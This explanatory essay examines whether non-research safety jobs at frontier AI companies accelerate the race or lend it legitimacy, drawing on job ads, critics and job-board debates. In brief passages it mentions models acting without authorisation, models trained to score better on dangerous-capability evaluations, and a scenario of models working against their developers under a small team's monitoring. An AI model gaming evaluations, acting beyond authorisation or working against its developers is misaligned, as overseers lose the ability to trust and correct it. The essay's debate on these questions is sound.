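# Security, evaluation, safeguards and policy jobs at frontier AI companies: do they speed up the race or lend it legitimacy?

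## The jobs, the two objections and the question

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They also employ people whose stated purpose is to reduce risk. Some do alignment research, which tries to make a model reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Others work in security (guarding the model against theft), evaluation (testing it for dangerous abilities), safeguards (stopping customers from misusing it) or policy (dealing with governments). These other jobs are called non-research safety roles. The name distinguishes them from alignment research, though it fits loosely, since OpenAI gives some of its evaluators the title "Researcher".

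People who worry about catastrophic AI risk often hear that jobs in security, evaluation, safeguards and policy are a safer choice than alignment research. The reason given is that nobody knows whether alignment can be solved, while theft and misuse are problems either way. Alignment research at frontier companies has long faced two objections: that it speeds up a company in a race, and that it makes the company look safer than it is. Do these objections also apply to the other four kinds of job?

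### How a safety framework works

Much of the work in all four roles centers on safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on the protections they require before training or releasing models of a given capability. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) suggests that this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within a year.

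Under such a framework, the company picks an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. It attaches standards of security and misuse prevention to that threshold, then tests each new model. If the model falls below the threshold, the company may release it under its existing protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have the stronger protections in place before releasing it. In an advertisement for engineers to build these tests, Anthropic describes the task as finding out when models cross its thresholds and "require heightened security". The companies write and revise the thresholds themselves.

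### What the jobs involve

The fullest public descriptions of these jobs are the companies' own advertisements. These are decent evidence of what a company wants done, but weaker evidence of what employees do day to day. Companies also write them to attract applicants who care about safety, which makes the commercial duties listed in some of them more significant.

Above all, security staff protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring or account checks. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) describes a job that pays $405,000 to $485,000. The engineer builds the systems that control who and what can reach the training machines, issues and replaces credentials, designs the encryption for weights and training data, and hardens the pipeline that turns source code into running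 software. Other security staff monitor colleagues. The job in OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is largely writing and tuning rules that flag suspicious access, then investigating with the legal and personnel departments.

Insider-threat work has grown quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" posts. Anthropic also warned investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device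 in an executive conference room. Some of its staff had raised concerns about security practices since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to five people cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. None of this depends on alignment, though much of it is what any company with valuable trade secrets would do.

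Evaluators run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness*, the evaluator starts from a threat model, an account of how a real attacker would proceed, and turns it into tasks, a scoring guide and advice on where a threshold should lie. Evaluators also maintain old tests, which can go stale or break unnoticed. The results go into reports "that leadership can trust during high-stakes launches" and into the system card, which a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and protections.

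Anthropic has advertised two jobs under the title *Research Operations, External Artifacts*. One is for a specialist who assembles system cards, which involves getting drafts from dozens of researchers, editing them, and pushing back when an explanation doesn't make sense. The other is for someone who produces risk reports, which assess the most serious potential risks from the company's models and give its reasons for thinking a model is safe to deploy under its framework.

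However, a job advertised as "evaluation" may involve much besides safety. The manager described in Anthropic's advertisement *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* coordinates tests of "capability, safety, and competitive positioning", tracks which scores meet the standard for marketing materials, and builds dashboards that let colleagues intervene when a model in training scores badly. Someone who took that job to detect bioweapons risks would spend a lot of time on product launches.

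Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a deployed model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, account checks and monitoring. Some safeguards staff build these systems and others operate them. The analyst in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) reviews conversations and accounts that the systems have flagged for possible malware or hacking, decides what to do about each, escalates the unusual or severe cases, and tells engineers about the detectors' mistakes. The job includes weekend call-outs and pays $285,000 to $330,000. In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for work on preventing misuse, some of them specifically on radiological and nuclear harm, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. Here too, protective work overlaps with commercial work. The investigator in Anthropic's *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator* pursues fraud and scams but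 also distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of the company's own. Blocking distillation protects the company's lead over its rivals, though it may have other benefits too.

There are two rather different kinds of policy job, one of which focuses on the company itself. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, a generalist who would check whether the company's conduct matches its framework, help set goals for better protections and propose revisions. By July, the job advertised under the same title was more operational. The manager would keep a record of which obligations each model triggers, collect the security and safeguards reviews before each launch, and take new versions of the policy to the board.

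The other kind of job deals with governments. One Anthropic policy post involves turning parts of the company's framework into proposals for transparency legislation, representing the company in standards bodies, and handling the policy side of every major release. Another, Anthropic's *External Affairs, US Federal*, involves building advocacy campaigns and relationships with Democrats in the House of Representatives. Anthropic's *Join our team* shows that the company has also sought a separate lead for state and local affairs in each of four US regions. An outsider would call much of this work lobbying. The policy organisation also includes a technical team that studies what advanced models can do, as Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* shows.

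### The objections as critics first made them

The standard example of the acceleration objection is reinforcement learning from human feedback. After its first round of training, a language model only predicts how a text continues. Usually, people then compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Developers can use this method to instil behaviour they could not write down as a rule, so many people count it as an alignment technique. It also made models much easier to use, and therefore easier to sell.

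80,000 Hours explains that systems that do what people want are more useful, so they attract more users and others build on them. The method has thus "arguably" sped up the field and cut the time left for dealing with the remaining risks. The hedge is warranted, since nobody can rerun the past decade without the method. The same guide still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance. It also notes that if AI progress slows while computing power keeps accumulating, later progress could be more abrupt and more dangerous. Even so, the example shows that a success in safety can bring forward what safety researchers fear. A job's acceleration cost is the harm it does by bringing forward the building or release of more capable models.

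That downside matters more in a race. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes all frontier companies to underinvest in safety because they lose so much by falling behind. If so, a company may spend the time it gains through safety work on its next model.

The legitimation objection is that these jobs can make a company appear safer or more acceptable than its conduct warrants. The resulting harm is the job's legitimation cost. For example, a company that employs respected alignment researchers and publishes their papers appears to have the problem under control. Legislators may then hold off on regulation, customers may worry less, and a talented engineer with doubts may accept a job there. If the research has not made the models much safer, the company has not earned that confidence. Critics also use the term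 "safetywashing" for presenting work as safety work, or a company as safe, when the effect on safety is small or absent.

This can happen even when everyone is sincere. Benton describes former colleagues at Anthropic who are terrified of the systems they are building and want to do right by the world. People like that are more convincing than a hired spokesman would be, which is part of the problem according to the legitimation objection.

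### Why the four roles look exempt

Model theft, misuse and bad law are dangerous whether or not alignment is solved. If alignment turns out to be impossible, or nobody manages it in time, alignment research achieves little, but it is still a bad idea to let a hostile government steal a model or a customer plan an attack with one. If alignment succeeds, a model that faithfully carries out its operator's wishes will carry out a thief's just as faithfully. Work on these dangers therefore appeals to people who are unsure whether alignment is solvable, and some advisers act on this reasoning. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. The effective altruism movement's job board lists Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* under "direct high impact on an important cause".

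The argument that this work is useful even if alignment fails is sound as far as it goes, but it is a reply to people who think safety work is futile. Neither objection above is about futility, and reinforcement learning from human feedback drew the acceleration objection because it worked.

Even when a job's benefits don't depend on whether alignment is solved, the harm it does can. Developing a powerful model six months sooner does little harm if developers already know how to make it safe, but may do a great deal if they don't. So someone who chooses security over research because they are pessimistic about alignment has the most reason to worry about acceleration. Public confidence in a company is also most dangerous when the company hasn't solved the problem the public thinks it has. The pessimist's work would still be useful if alignment failed, but they also have to consider what harm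 it could do in that case.

### Three routes of harm

The most obvious way these jobs can speed up the race is by adding labour, either directly to building models or by freeing other people's time. OpenAI's advertisement for insider-threat engineers lists "enabling researchers" among the tenets of its security team. The manager in Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Security* has to balance security controls against "research velocity", and a good manager will presumably find protections that slow researchers less. The evaluation dashboards mentioned earlier feed directly into training. An analyst who reads flagged accounts all day speeds up development far less. The effect therefore varies greatly between jobs, and the advertisements give no way to measure it.

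Permitted releases are harder to see, because they can come from protective work done well. Under a safety framework, a model that crosses a threshold can't be released until the protections are ready, so the people who prepare them also clear the way for release. Companies are fairly open about this. OpenAI, in *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, calls mitigation "paramount to OpenAI's ability to continue deploying models safely", and Anthropic wants its security manager to meet framework commitments "on aggressive timelines". All four roles contribute: policy staff write the condition, evaluators determine whether it applies, and security and safeguards staff satisfy it. Protections could also encourage releases without any written rule, through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protection has made each risky act less dangerous, as a driver might who trusts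 the brakes. Executives who feel well protected may release sooner, or release more.

Whether a release permitted by protective work counts as harm depends on what the company would have done without that work. If it would have waited, the work brought a dangerous model into use earlier, but if it would have released the model anyway, the work made the release less dangerous and did no harm in this way. Anthropic asks its framework manager for sound judgement "when launch timelines and safety obligations collide", so it expects such conflicts, but we can't tell from this which side would give way.

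Borrowed credibility means that a job gives the company a reputation its conduct may not deserve. Anthropic is open about this interest in reputation in its job advertisements. Part of producing a system card there is making sure that the company's "public safety story reads as one coherent account". The same advertisement calls for honest prose and presents the card as a way to hold the company accountable, and a truthful card could well lower a reader's opinion of a model. Anthropic's policy post includes building trust with policymakers, and the company says that even its security engineering team "maintains the trust of our users and society". Such trust is good when a company has earned it, but recruitment can build some of it before a new employee has protected anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* treats the hiring itself as the company's answer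 to critics who call it a doomsayer.

A job at a frontier AI company can speed up the race by adding labour or allowing releases to go ahead, and it can lend the race legitimacy by giving the company credibility. The same job can do much more of one harm than the other. A lobbyist contributes almost nothing to training a model but may do a lot for the company's standing in Congress, while a security engineer with no public profile may do the work that lets a release go ahead.

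The counterfactual effect of taking a job, good or bad, is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. It depends partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. An exceptional candidate for a hard-to-fill security post might prevent a theft that nobody else would have prevented, but might also help the next model meet its security threshold a month sooner. An applicant needs to know which effect is larger in that role at that company.

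## The view that no job at a racing company escapes the objections

Some critics say that nobody who fears catastrophic AI should work at a frontier AI company in any role. Joe Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the development of superintelligence halted. Software engineers often ask him whether they should take such a job, and he explains in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025) why he always says no.

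### Rogero's argument

He starts from the companies' main product, research that makes AI more capable. That research brings machines that surpass humans closer, and he thinks no company is on track to keep such machines compatible with human life. Without a reliable way to align them, he argues, frontier research hastens extinction, and helping with it is by default one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. Readers who think the companies have decent odds of solving alignment will not accept this argument.

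Many applicants reply that they would only do safety work. Rogero thinks this misses the problem, because most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" (scaling means training ever larger models) and leaves the hard problems unsolved. Enabling scaling is the acceleration objection, and excusing it is the legitimation objection. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which could show engineers how to make models more efficient. Rogero has written in a comment that he supports many forms of alignment research and expects many to advance capabilities little or not at all. He objects to doing it inside these companies because he expects them to use any work that can advance capabilities for that purpose.

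He also thinks the pressure to stay at the frontier distorts what employees think and say, so that they safetywash without meaning to. Some evidence supports this. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics staff at technology companies, found that employers tended to judge people by product metrics, so anyone who stalled a launch over an ethical concern risked their promotion. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, describes a subtler pressure there. Employees who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good can see keeping it ahead as altruistic, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

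Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by Futurism, Sharma wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but gave no specifics. In the same letter, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, Sharma lists defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism as an achievement and mentions getting them into production. So whatever the pressure was, it didn't stop the team from building something useful. People who quit are also more likely to write such letters than contented colleagues are.

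### Warning, steering and "better me than the alternative"

One common defence of these jobs is that insiders can blow the whistle. Rogero has some sympathy for it, but doubts that a new hire would be much use, because companies keep sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already plan to speak up. A company may sideline anyone who speaks up, so a would-be whistleblower has only one chance and may wait too long to take it. There may also never be an obvious time to act, since evidence that alarms an insider may not seem conclusive to a legislator.

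Events in September 2026 count partly against him. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people who still led teams there agreed in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Public attention to AI risk then surged, helped by company heads calling for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, 2026). Insiders said what they believed, and people listened because of where they worked, even without conclusive evidence. Still, Coxon had spent three years on research into training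 models and the other two were team leads, so an analyst who reviews flagged accounts might not get the same hearing.

Rogero thinks nobody joining now could slow development from inside, and points out that many safety-focused people at OpenAI left. Insiders have had slightly more influence as a group. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that, partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. However, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, and a new employee who signed such a letter would probably add very little to its effect.

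The most important defence for the four roles is "better me than the alternative", the argument that someone will take the job, so it should be someone who cares about safety. Rogero identifies three assumptions in this argument.

- You wouldn't do the job better than the next candidate, so your work wouldn't speed anything up. He grants that this may be true, though he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job.
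- Your work would improve safety. He doubts this for the reasons above.
- You couldn't do more good elsewhere. He calls this an unforced error, because many policymakers are worried in private and most of the American public supports regulation. He suggests government institutes, policy groups and independent evaluators, though other critics object to the evaluators too.

The first two assumptions conflict in a job like security, where the skill that prevents a theft can also bring a release forward. An applicant who counts the extra good they would do compared with a replacement must also count any extra harm.

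*A frontier AI company should shut down* disputes the "someone else will build it" argument as it applies to a whole company. It argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it feared its own product, its rivals and the government might well behave differently. That is plausible, but one person declining a job offer would not send the same signal.

Commenters under Rogero's post argued about how small a benefit could justify a job. One supposed that the companies have a 20 percent chance of aligning superintelligence, and said that raising it to 20.01 percent would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. Another asked what would be lost if nonprofit researchers, given enough time, had an 80 percent chance of solving the problem themselves. If either group's success would be enough and the two chances are independent, the extra 0.01 percentage points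 matter only in the 20 percent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. Taking time from the nonprofits does harm in the 80 percent of cases where the companies fail, so lowering the nonprofits' chances by just 0.0025 points cancels the gain. The figures are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how likely outsiders are to solve alignment. If they have little chance, losing time does much less harm.

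### Ellen's argument and the replies

Remmelt Ellen puts more weight on appearances. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) gives four reasons. First, safety researchers can't keep up with colleagues who make models ever more complex and connected. Second, their techniques help to build products, and their research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas. Third, managers under competitive pressure can move them to work they never agreed to do. Ellen had heard second-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on its Gemini models, but could not confirm it. Fourth, looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and sell to customers.

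One commenter summarized this as the claim that better work by a company's safety team raises the company's perceived safety much more than its actual safety, and Ellen accepted that summary. She thinks the actual gain is close to zero because nobody can adequately control general-purpose systems at the current pace of scaling. In her view, outside restriction would help, but people who feel reassured are less likely to demand it.

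The same commenter replied that outsiders can hardly tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one, so one more good researcher does little for the company's image. Ellen called this a fair argument, and it is a serious problem for the view as career advice. If a senator is reassured just because a company has a security team, it makes no difference whether the company hired its first or its third choice, unless outsiders would recognise the person's name.

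Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people stay away, less skilled and less motivated people will fill the jobs, the safetywashing will continue slightly less effectively, and the company's shared beliefs will drift towards carelessness. Ellen replied that this treats the decision as an individual one, and that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community might see the need to restrict the companies. Ellen's argument is stronger against advertising the jobs than against taking one, because a career adviser reaches thousands of people while an applicant decides only for themselves.

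Ellen had already complained to 80,000 Hours in May 2023 about its job board. The board listed an OpenAI job supporting staff computers and audiovisual equipment, and an Anthropic product manager job, under AI safety. Ellen thought other listings looked like lobbying. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that the board listed such roles because working at these companies, even in non-safety roles, could be the best career step for some readers. By that reasoning, the support jobs were listed for the experience and connections they offered, which a reader browsing a list of safety jobs could easily miss. Raemon, a writer on the same forums, later argued that the board should drop OpenAI's jobs altogether.

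80,000 Hours made some concessions. It removed a software engineering job that Ellen had flagged. Barnes, who manages the board, said it had also removed a prompt engineering job and restored links that had accidentally disappeared to its article on the downsides of working at frontier AI companies. When 80,000 Hours updated that article in May 2024, it said the past year's events had made it more concerned about such work, and summed up its view as "it's complicated".

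### How far the argument reaches the four roles

Rogero closes by advising people, whatever their skills, to avoid any organisation that is explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence. His reasons, though, are mostly about researchers.

Evaluation is the role that both critics discuss directly. Rogero says developers can train models to score better on dangerous-capability evaluations. Ellen says a capability-monitoring team is good marketing, because clients will take it as a sign that the models are powerful enough to need one. The commenter who disagreed with Ellen thought good monitoring could just as well make outsiders more worried.

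On policy, Ellen guesses that AI companies will lobby as other technology companies do, to open markets and avoid real restrictions, whereas 80,000 Hours had guessed that many of the top companies would lobby for things that reduce existential risk. Rogero doesn't discuss company lobbyists, but he thinks the companies' safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence, which is awkward for anyone whose job is to turn a framework into legislation. He wants worried people to work on policy outside the companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* likewise recommends that individuals consider leaving research for policy work outside the companies. These critics think policy work can be useful, but they object to doing it for an employer with a stake in the result.

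Neither critic makes a case against guarding model weights or blocking misuse, so extending their objections to these jobs is an inference, and much of Rogero's argument doesn't apply. A security engineer can do good without solving alignment, steering the company or blowing the whistle. Rogero has also said that he chiefly advises against work that brings superintelligence closer. Preventing theft of the weights doesn't obviously do that, and may slow the race by denying a rival a shortcut. His objection to work that "enables or excuses" still applies, because the engineer may help a model meet the conditions for release and may make the company look responsible.

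Rogero's pessimism also counts against these jobs, a point their advocates tend to overlook. He thinks that if Anthropic builds superintelligence at about the same speed as everyone else, everyone dies, however hard Anthropic tries to align it. Security work is supposed to be valuable whether or not alignment succeeds, but if failure means that the company's own model kills everyone, preventing theft matters much less and at most delays extinction.

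The objections apply less to work on preventing misuse if the danger comes from people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and that the basic danger is the power AI will give people, including easier routes to dangerous technologies. Someone who agrees has reason to avoid alignment research and to block bioweapons requests, although blocking them at one company doesn't affect other companies' models.

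### The argument from complicity

Some people object to these jobs regardless of their effects. The companies are exposing billions of people to a risk of death they never agreed to, and some of the companies' own staff think the risk is large. On this view, people should not take part in such a project even if refusing changes nothing.

"Someone else will do it" is a weak reply to this view. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Judged only by its consequences, accepting is the better choice. Williams thought this left out George's integrity, the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. A consequentialist would answer that George is keeping his hands clean at the expense of the people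 the zealous chemist's weapons will kill.

Even someone who accepts the principle has to decide what counts as taking part. A doctor who treats inmates in a brutal prison works for the prison without furthering its brutality. An analyst who stops a customer from planning an attack looks much like that doctor. The security engineer is a harder case, because the company couldn't carry on without protecting its weights, but the people trying to steal them might do more harm with them. An evaluator's position depends on whether a bad result can stop a release. A lobbyist who argues against restrictions is defending the project itself, and so has the weakest claim not to be taking part.

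### What the consequentialist version needs

The case against these jobs based on their effects holds only if several things are true. One more hire would have to make dangerous models arrive noticeably sooner, by adding labour, freeing colleagues' time or making executives bolder. The releases that protective staff make possible would have to be ones the company would otherwise have delayed. Tests would have to serve as cover for releases more often than they stop or change them, and policy staff would have to weaken regulation more than they strengthen it. Legislators, customers and recruits would have to trust the company more because of its safety staff, and demand less of it as a result.

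Rogero and Ellen support these claims with examples and with reasoning about incentives, but they don't measure any of them.

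## The view that security and other risk-specific jobs do good at any employer

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose job board Ellen criticised, sorts jobs by what they do. It thinks a person can reduce risk by working at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, provided the job targets one of the main risks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has likewise argued that a job at a harmful company can be good.

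### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours agrees with the critics about most jobs at frontier AI companies. It thinks the overwhelming majority speed up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Researchers and engineers do this directly, while staff in sales, marketing, fundraising or personnel do it indirectly by making the company more successful. 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in openings for people who bring products to market.

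The exceptions are jobs that target specific catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours lists technical safety research, some governance work, running policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and information security. It thinks these jobs accelerate AI less than most, often reduce risk more than they increase it, and in some cases might slow AI down. It doesn't say which jobs might do that, but candidates include a security engineer whose controls make researchers wait for access and an evaluator whose results delay a release.

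It makes its strongest claim about security work, which it guesses is beneficial at any company, while communications work "very much isn't". This difference makes sense because a press officer helps the company do whatever it is already doing, so the value of the job depends on whether the company is doing good. Security staff help prevent theft, which would give the model to someone else without taking it away from an irresponsible company. You can think very badly of the company and still prefer one holder to two, unless your main fear is that a single company will gain too much power.

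80,000 Hours is more guarded about the other roles. It says that governance staff often do useful work but have a conflict of interest, because they help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors. It lists misuse as a major risk but doesn't assess safeguards jobs separately. It suggests nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research to people who want to develop dangerous-capability evaluations. Its claim that a job does good "regardless" of the employer therefore applies to security, not to all four roles.

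80,000 Hours also warns that people may end up in a different job from the one they applied for. It has heard of companies suggesting, during hiring, that applicants for risk-reducing roles try for other roles instead. It tells people to watch for changes in their work and to be ready to quit.

### How old the advice is

80,000 Hours first published the guide in June 2023 as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, and wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk. The current version has "some roles" instead. 80,000 Hours decided to revise the guide in May 2024 and published the revision that August. In September 2026 the guide was still dated August 2024, and its list of leading companies reflected the field as of that summer.

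The organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd discussed the question in May 2026 on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His short answer was still that it's complicated. He thought much of the disagreement came from differing views on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Two months later, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because transformative AI within five years now seemed quite plausible and a good outcome by default seemed relatively unlikely. The announcement included no change to listings at frontier AI companies, which is a little odd. If time is short and the default outcome is bad, jobs that target AI risk matter more, but so does the harm from any job that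 shortens the time further.

### Raemon and Barnes on security jobs

The most direct public argument on record about security jobs took place in July 2024, when Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI no longer deserved free help with recruitment. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, but had provided far less. It had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, misled the board. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought this took skill and inside knowledge that a public job board can't select for.

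Raemon raised security unprompted as the awkward case. The argument was that OpenAI clearly needs competent security staff, and that their work probably doesn't require a good safety culture to be useful. Raemon found this "somewhat plausible" and admitted to having no decisive reply, but still favoured removing the listings. In Raemon's view, OpenAI had exploited people who worry about AI risk, so they should stop supplying it with recruits and apply pressure, and OpenAI should find its own security staff if it wanted good ones.

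Conor Barnes, replying for the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusted it to put existential safety first. The board had therefore cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised. It kept security jobs because even a thoroughly reckless company wouldn't want its model to leak to competitors, and because a leak would be bad for the world. It also kept direct safety jobs, although Barnes expected those teams to lack political power and come second to the people building models. Raemon then dropped the point about security, calling Barnes's position reasonable and the disagreement weak.

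Barnes had the better argument here. Raemon's case for removing security job listings relied on putting pressure on OpenAI. But when another commenter, Ben Millwood, doubted that OpenAI cared about the listings, Raemon agreed that the critics had no bargaining power and that OpenAI was unlikely to change its policies in response. The only remaining reason to remove the listings was the effect on how the community thinks about OpenAI. That effect has some value, but removing them could leave a model less well protected.

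Other critics in the thread also treated security differently. Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, drafted a warning for the job board that compared OpenAI to a large tobacco company, but even this draft advised only against jobs outside computer security and safety. A commenter called Elizabeth argued that anyone able to do useful safety work at OpenAI would already know about its jobs, so a listing could only make the company look better. Elizabeth excluded security from this argument because a skilled security engineer might never have thought of applying. If that's right, a job board can do the most good by listing security jobs, since it may bring in people the company would otherwise have missed.

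### How to recognise a job that is safety in name only

Raemon pressed Barnes harder on research jobs, arguing that OpenAI couldn't simply call any job "alignment" and have it count, and asking what would show Barnes that a role was fake. Raemon cited an advertisement for OpenAI's Alignment Science team. Most of the listed duties, such as writing training code and running machine-learning experiments, would fit any research job at the company. Raemon saw a 60 percent chance that the job was really capabilities work with a token mention of alignment.

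Barnes relied mainly on how each team described its purpose, and didn't expect those descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Barnes would count it against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. Barnes was happy to list jobs on the Preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, but was warier of a team called Safety Systems, where safety work might blend into product work. Raemon replied that OpenAI had already broken a written promise to a safety team, so its written descriptions shouldn't count for much. The people who wrote them might also be deceiving themselves, or be wrong about what their research would achieve.

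Raemon was right that descriptions are weak evidence. Barnes's tests work even less well for the four roles than for research, because security teams have good reasons to publish very little and analysts who review flagged accounts publish nothing. For these jobs, it would be more useful to know what the team can block, how often managers overrule it, and how much time it spends on product launches. An applicant can ask about this at an interview, but someone running a job board will rarely find out.

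Fake security work is harder to sustain than fake alignment work. A company can benefit commercially from a machine-learning engineer whose job it has mislabelled "alignment", but a security engineer who secures nothing leaves its most valuable asset exposed. The more likely problem in security is a real job with mixed aims, in which someone who joined to protect model weights spends much of the week protecting product plans.

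In later comments, Barnes said the board's policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and invited readers to report any job that seemed to be safety work in name only. Barnes also ruled out listing a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than the next candidate, calling that too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. The board also would not list a job in which someone could do good only by doing it badly. This standard is stricter than "better me than the alternative" because the work itself has to be worth doing.

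### Whether a listing endorses the company

Barnes said the job board didn't endorse organisations. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, agreed that it endorsed roles, and said that a very harmful organisation could still have a job in which the right person did a lot of good. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would see an endorsement anyway, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good with their careers. He proposed splitting the board into one section for organisations 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and another for any role that might be useful. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10 percent of the board's users took a listing as some kind of endorsement. Nobody in the thread produced such a survey.

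Habryka wanted blunter warnings instead. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it can't give bad ratings. Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the comparison but preferred more courteous wording, partly because a company may treat an adviser as hostile if the adviser calls it a hostile place to work.

Barnes changed the text on OpenAI's listings twice. Before the exchange, the text described OpenAI as a "leading" company and mentioned news stories about its safety work. The July 5 version said that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions there and didn't necessarily recommend others. By August 8, "recommend specific positions" had become "post specific opportunities", "leading" had become "frontier", and the link to the career guide referred to "concerns about doing harm" instead of "considerations". The text also included a note about OpenAI's personnel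 practices. Raemon called this an improvement. The board didn't adopt Raemon's suggestion that it tell applicants to judge for themselves whether a role was net positive.

With these changes, advertising the jobs lends the companies less legitimacy, though nobody knows how much less. The changes matter little to whether a security engineer should accept an offer, since the job board's wording doesn't affect how well the engineer protects the model.

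### Cheap precautions at a careless company

Even a careless company wants the work discussed so far done, but a related argument concerns work it doesn't much care about. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a company in a rush that pays lip service to AI risk and employs ten people who take seriously the danger of a model working against its developers. They have little influence, so they can only adopt precautions that the company finds easier to tolerate than to stop. These must take few resources, and colleagues will undo any that make their own work harder. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 percent of the company's computing power, and thinks they could still substantially reduce the risk if they were very thoughtful.

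Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that even so few people might matter because the first precautions are the easiest and do the most good. A company can therefore become much safer while still doing far less than a careful developer would.

The most serious objection came from a commenter under *Ten people on the inside* whom others addressed as Rohin. He said that almost no useful precautions can be taken without disrupting other people's work, because large companies run complicated systems and even getting information means bothering someone. He allowed a partial exception for checking the company's internal use of its models after the fact. He also thought 0.3 percent of the computing power was more realistic than 3 percent. Another commenter said 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team and then withheld.

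Shlegeris was writing about misaligned models, but his two conditions are also a useful test for the four roles. An analyst who reviews flagged accounts easily meets them, because the work happens after the fact and doesn't slow researchers. Evaluators can run their tests with little friction until a result threatens a launch date. Security staff do badly on the test because strict access controls annoy everyone, but unlike the ten, they have executives who want their work done to prevent theft.

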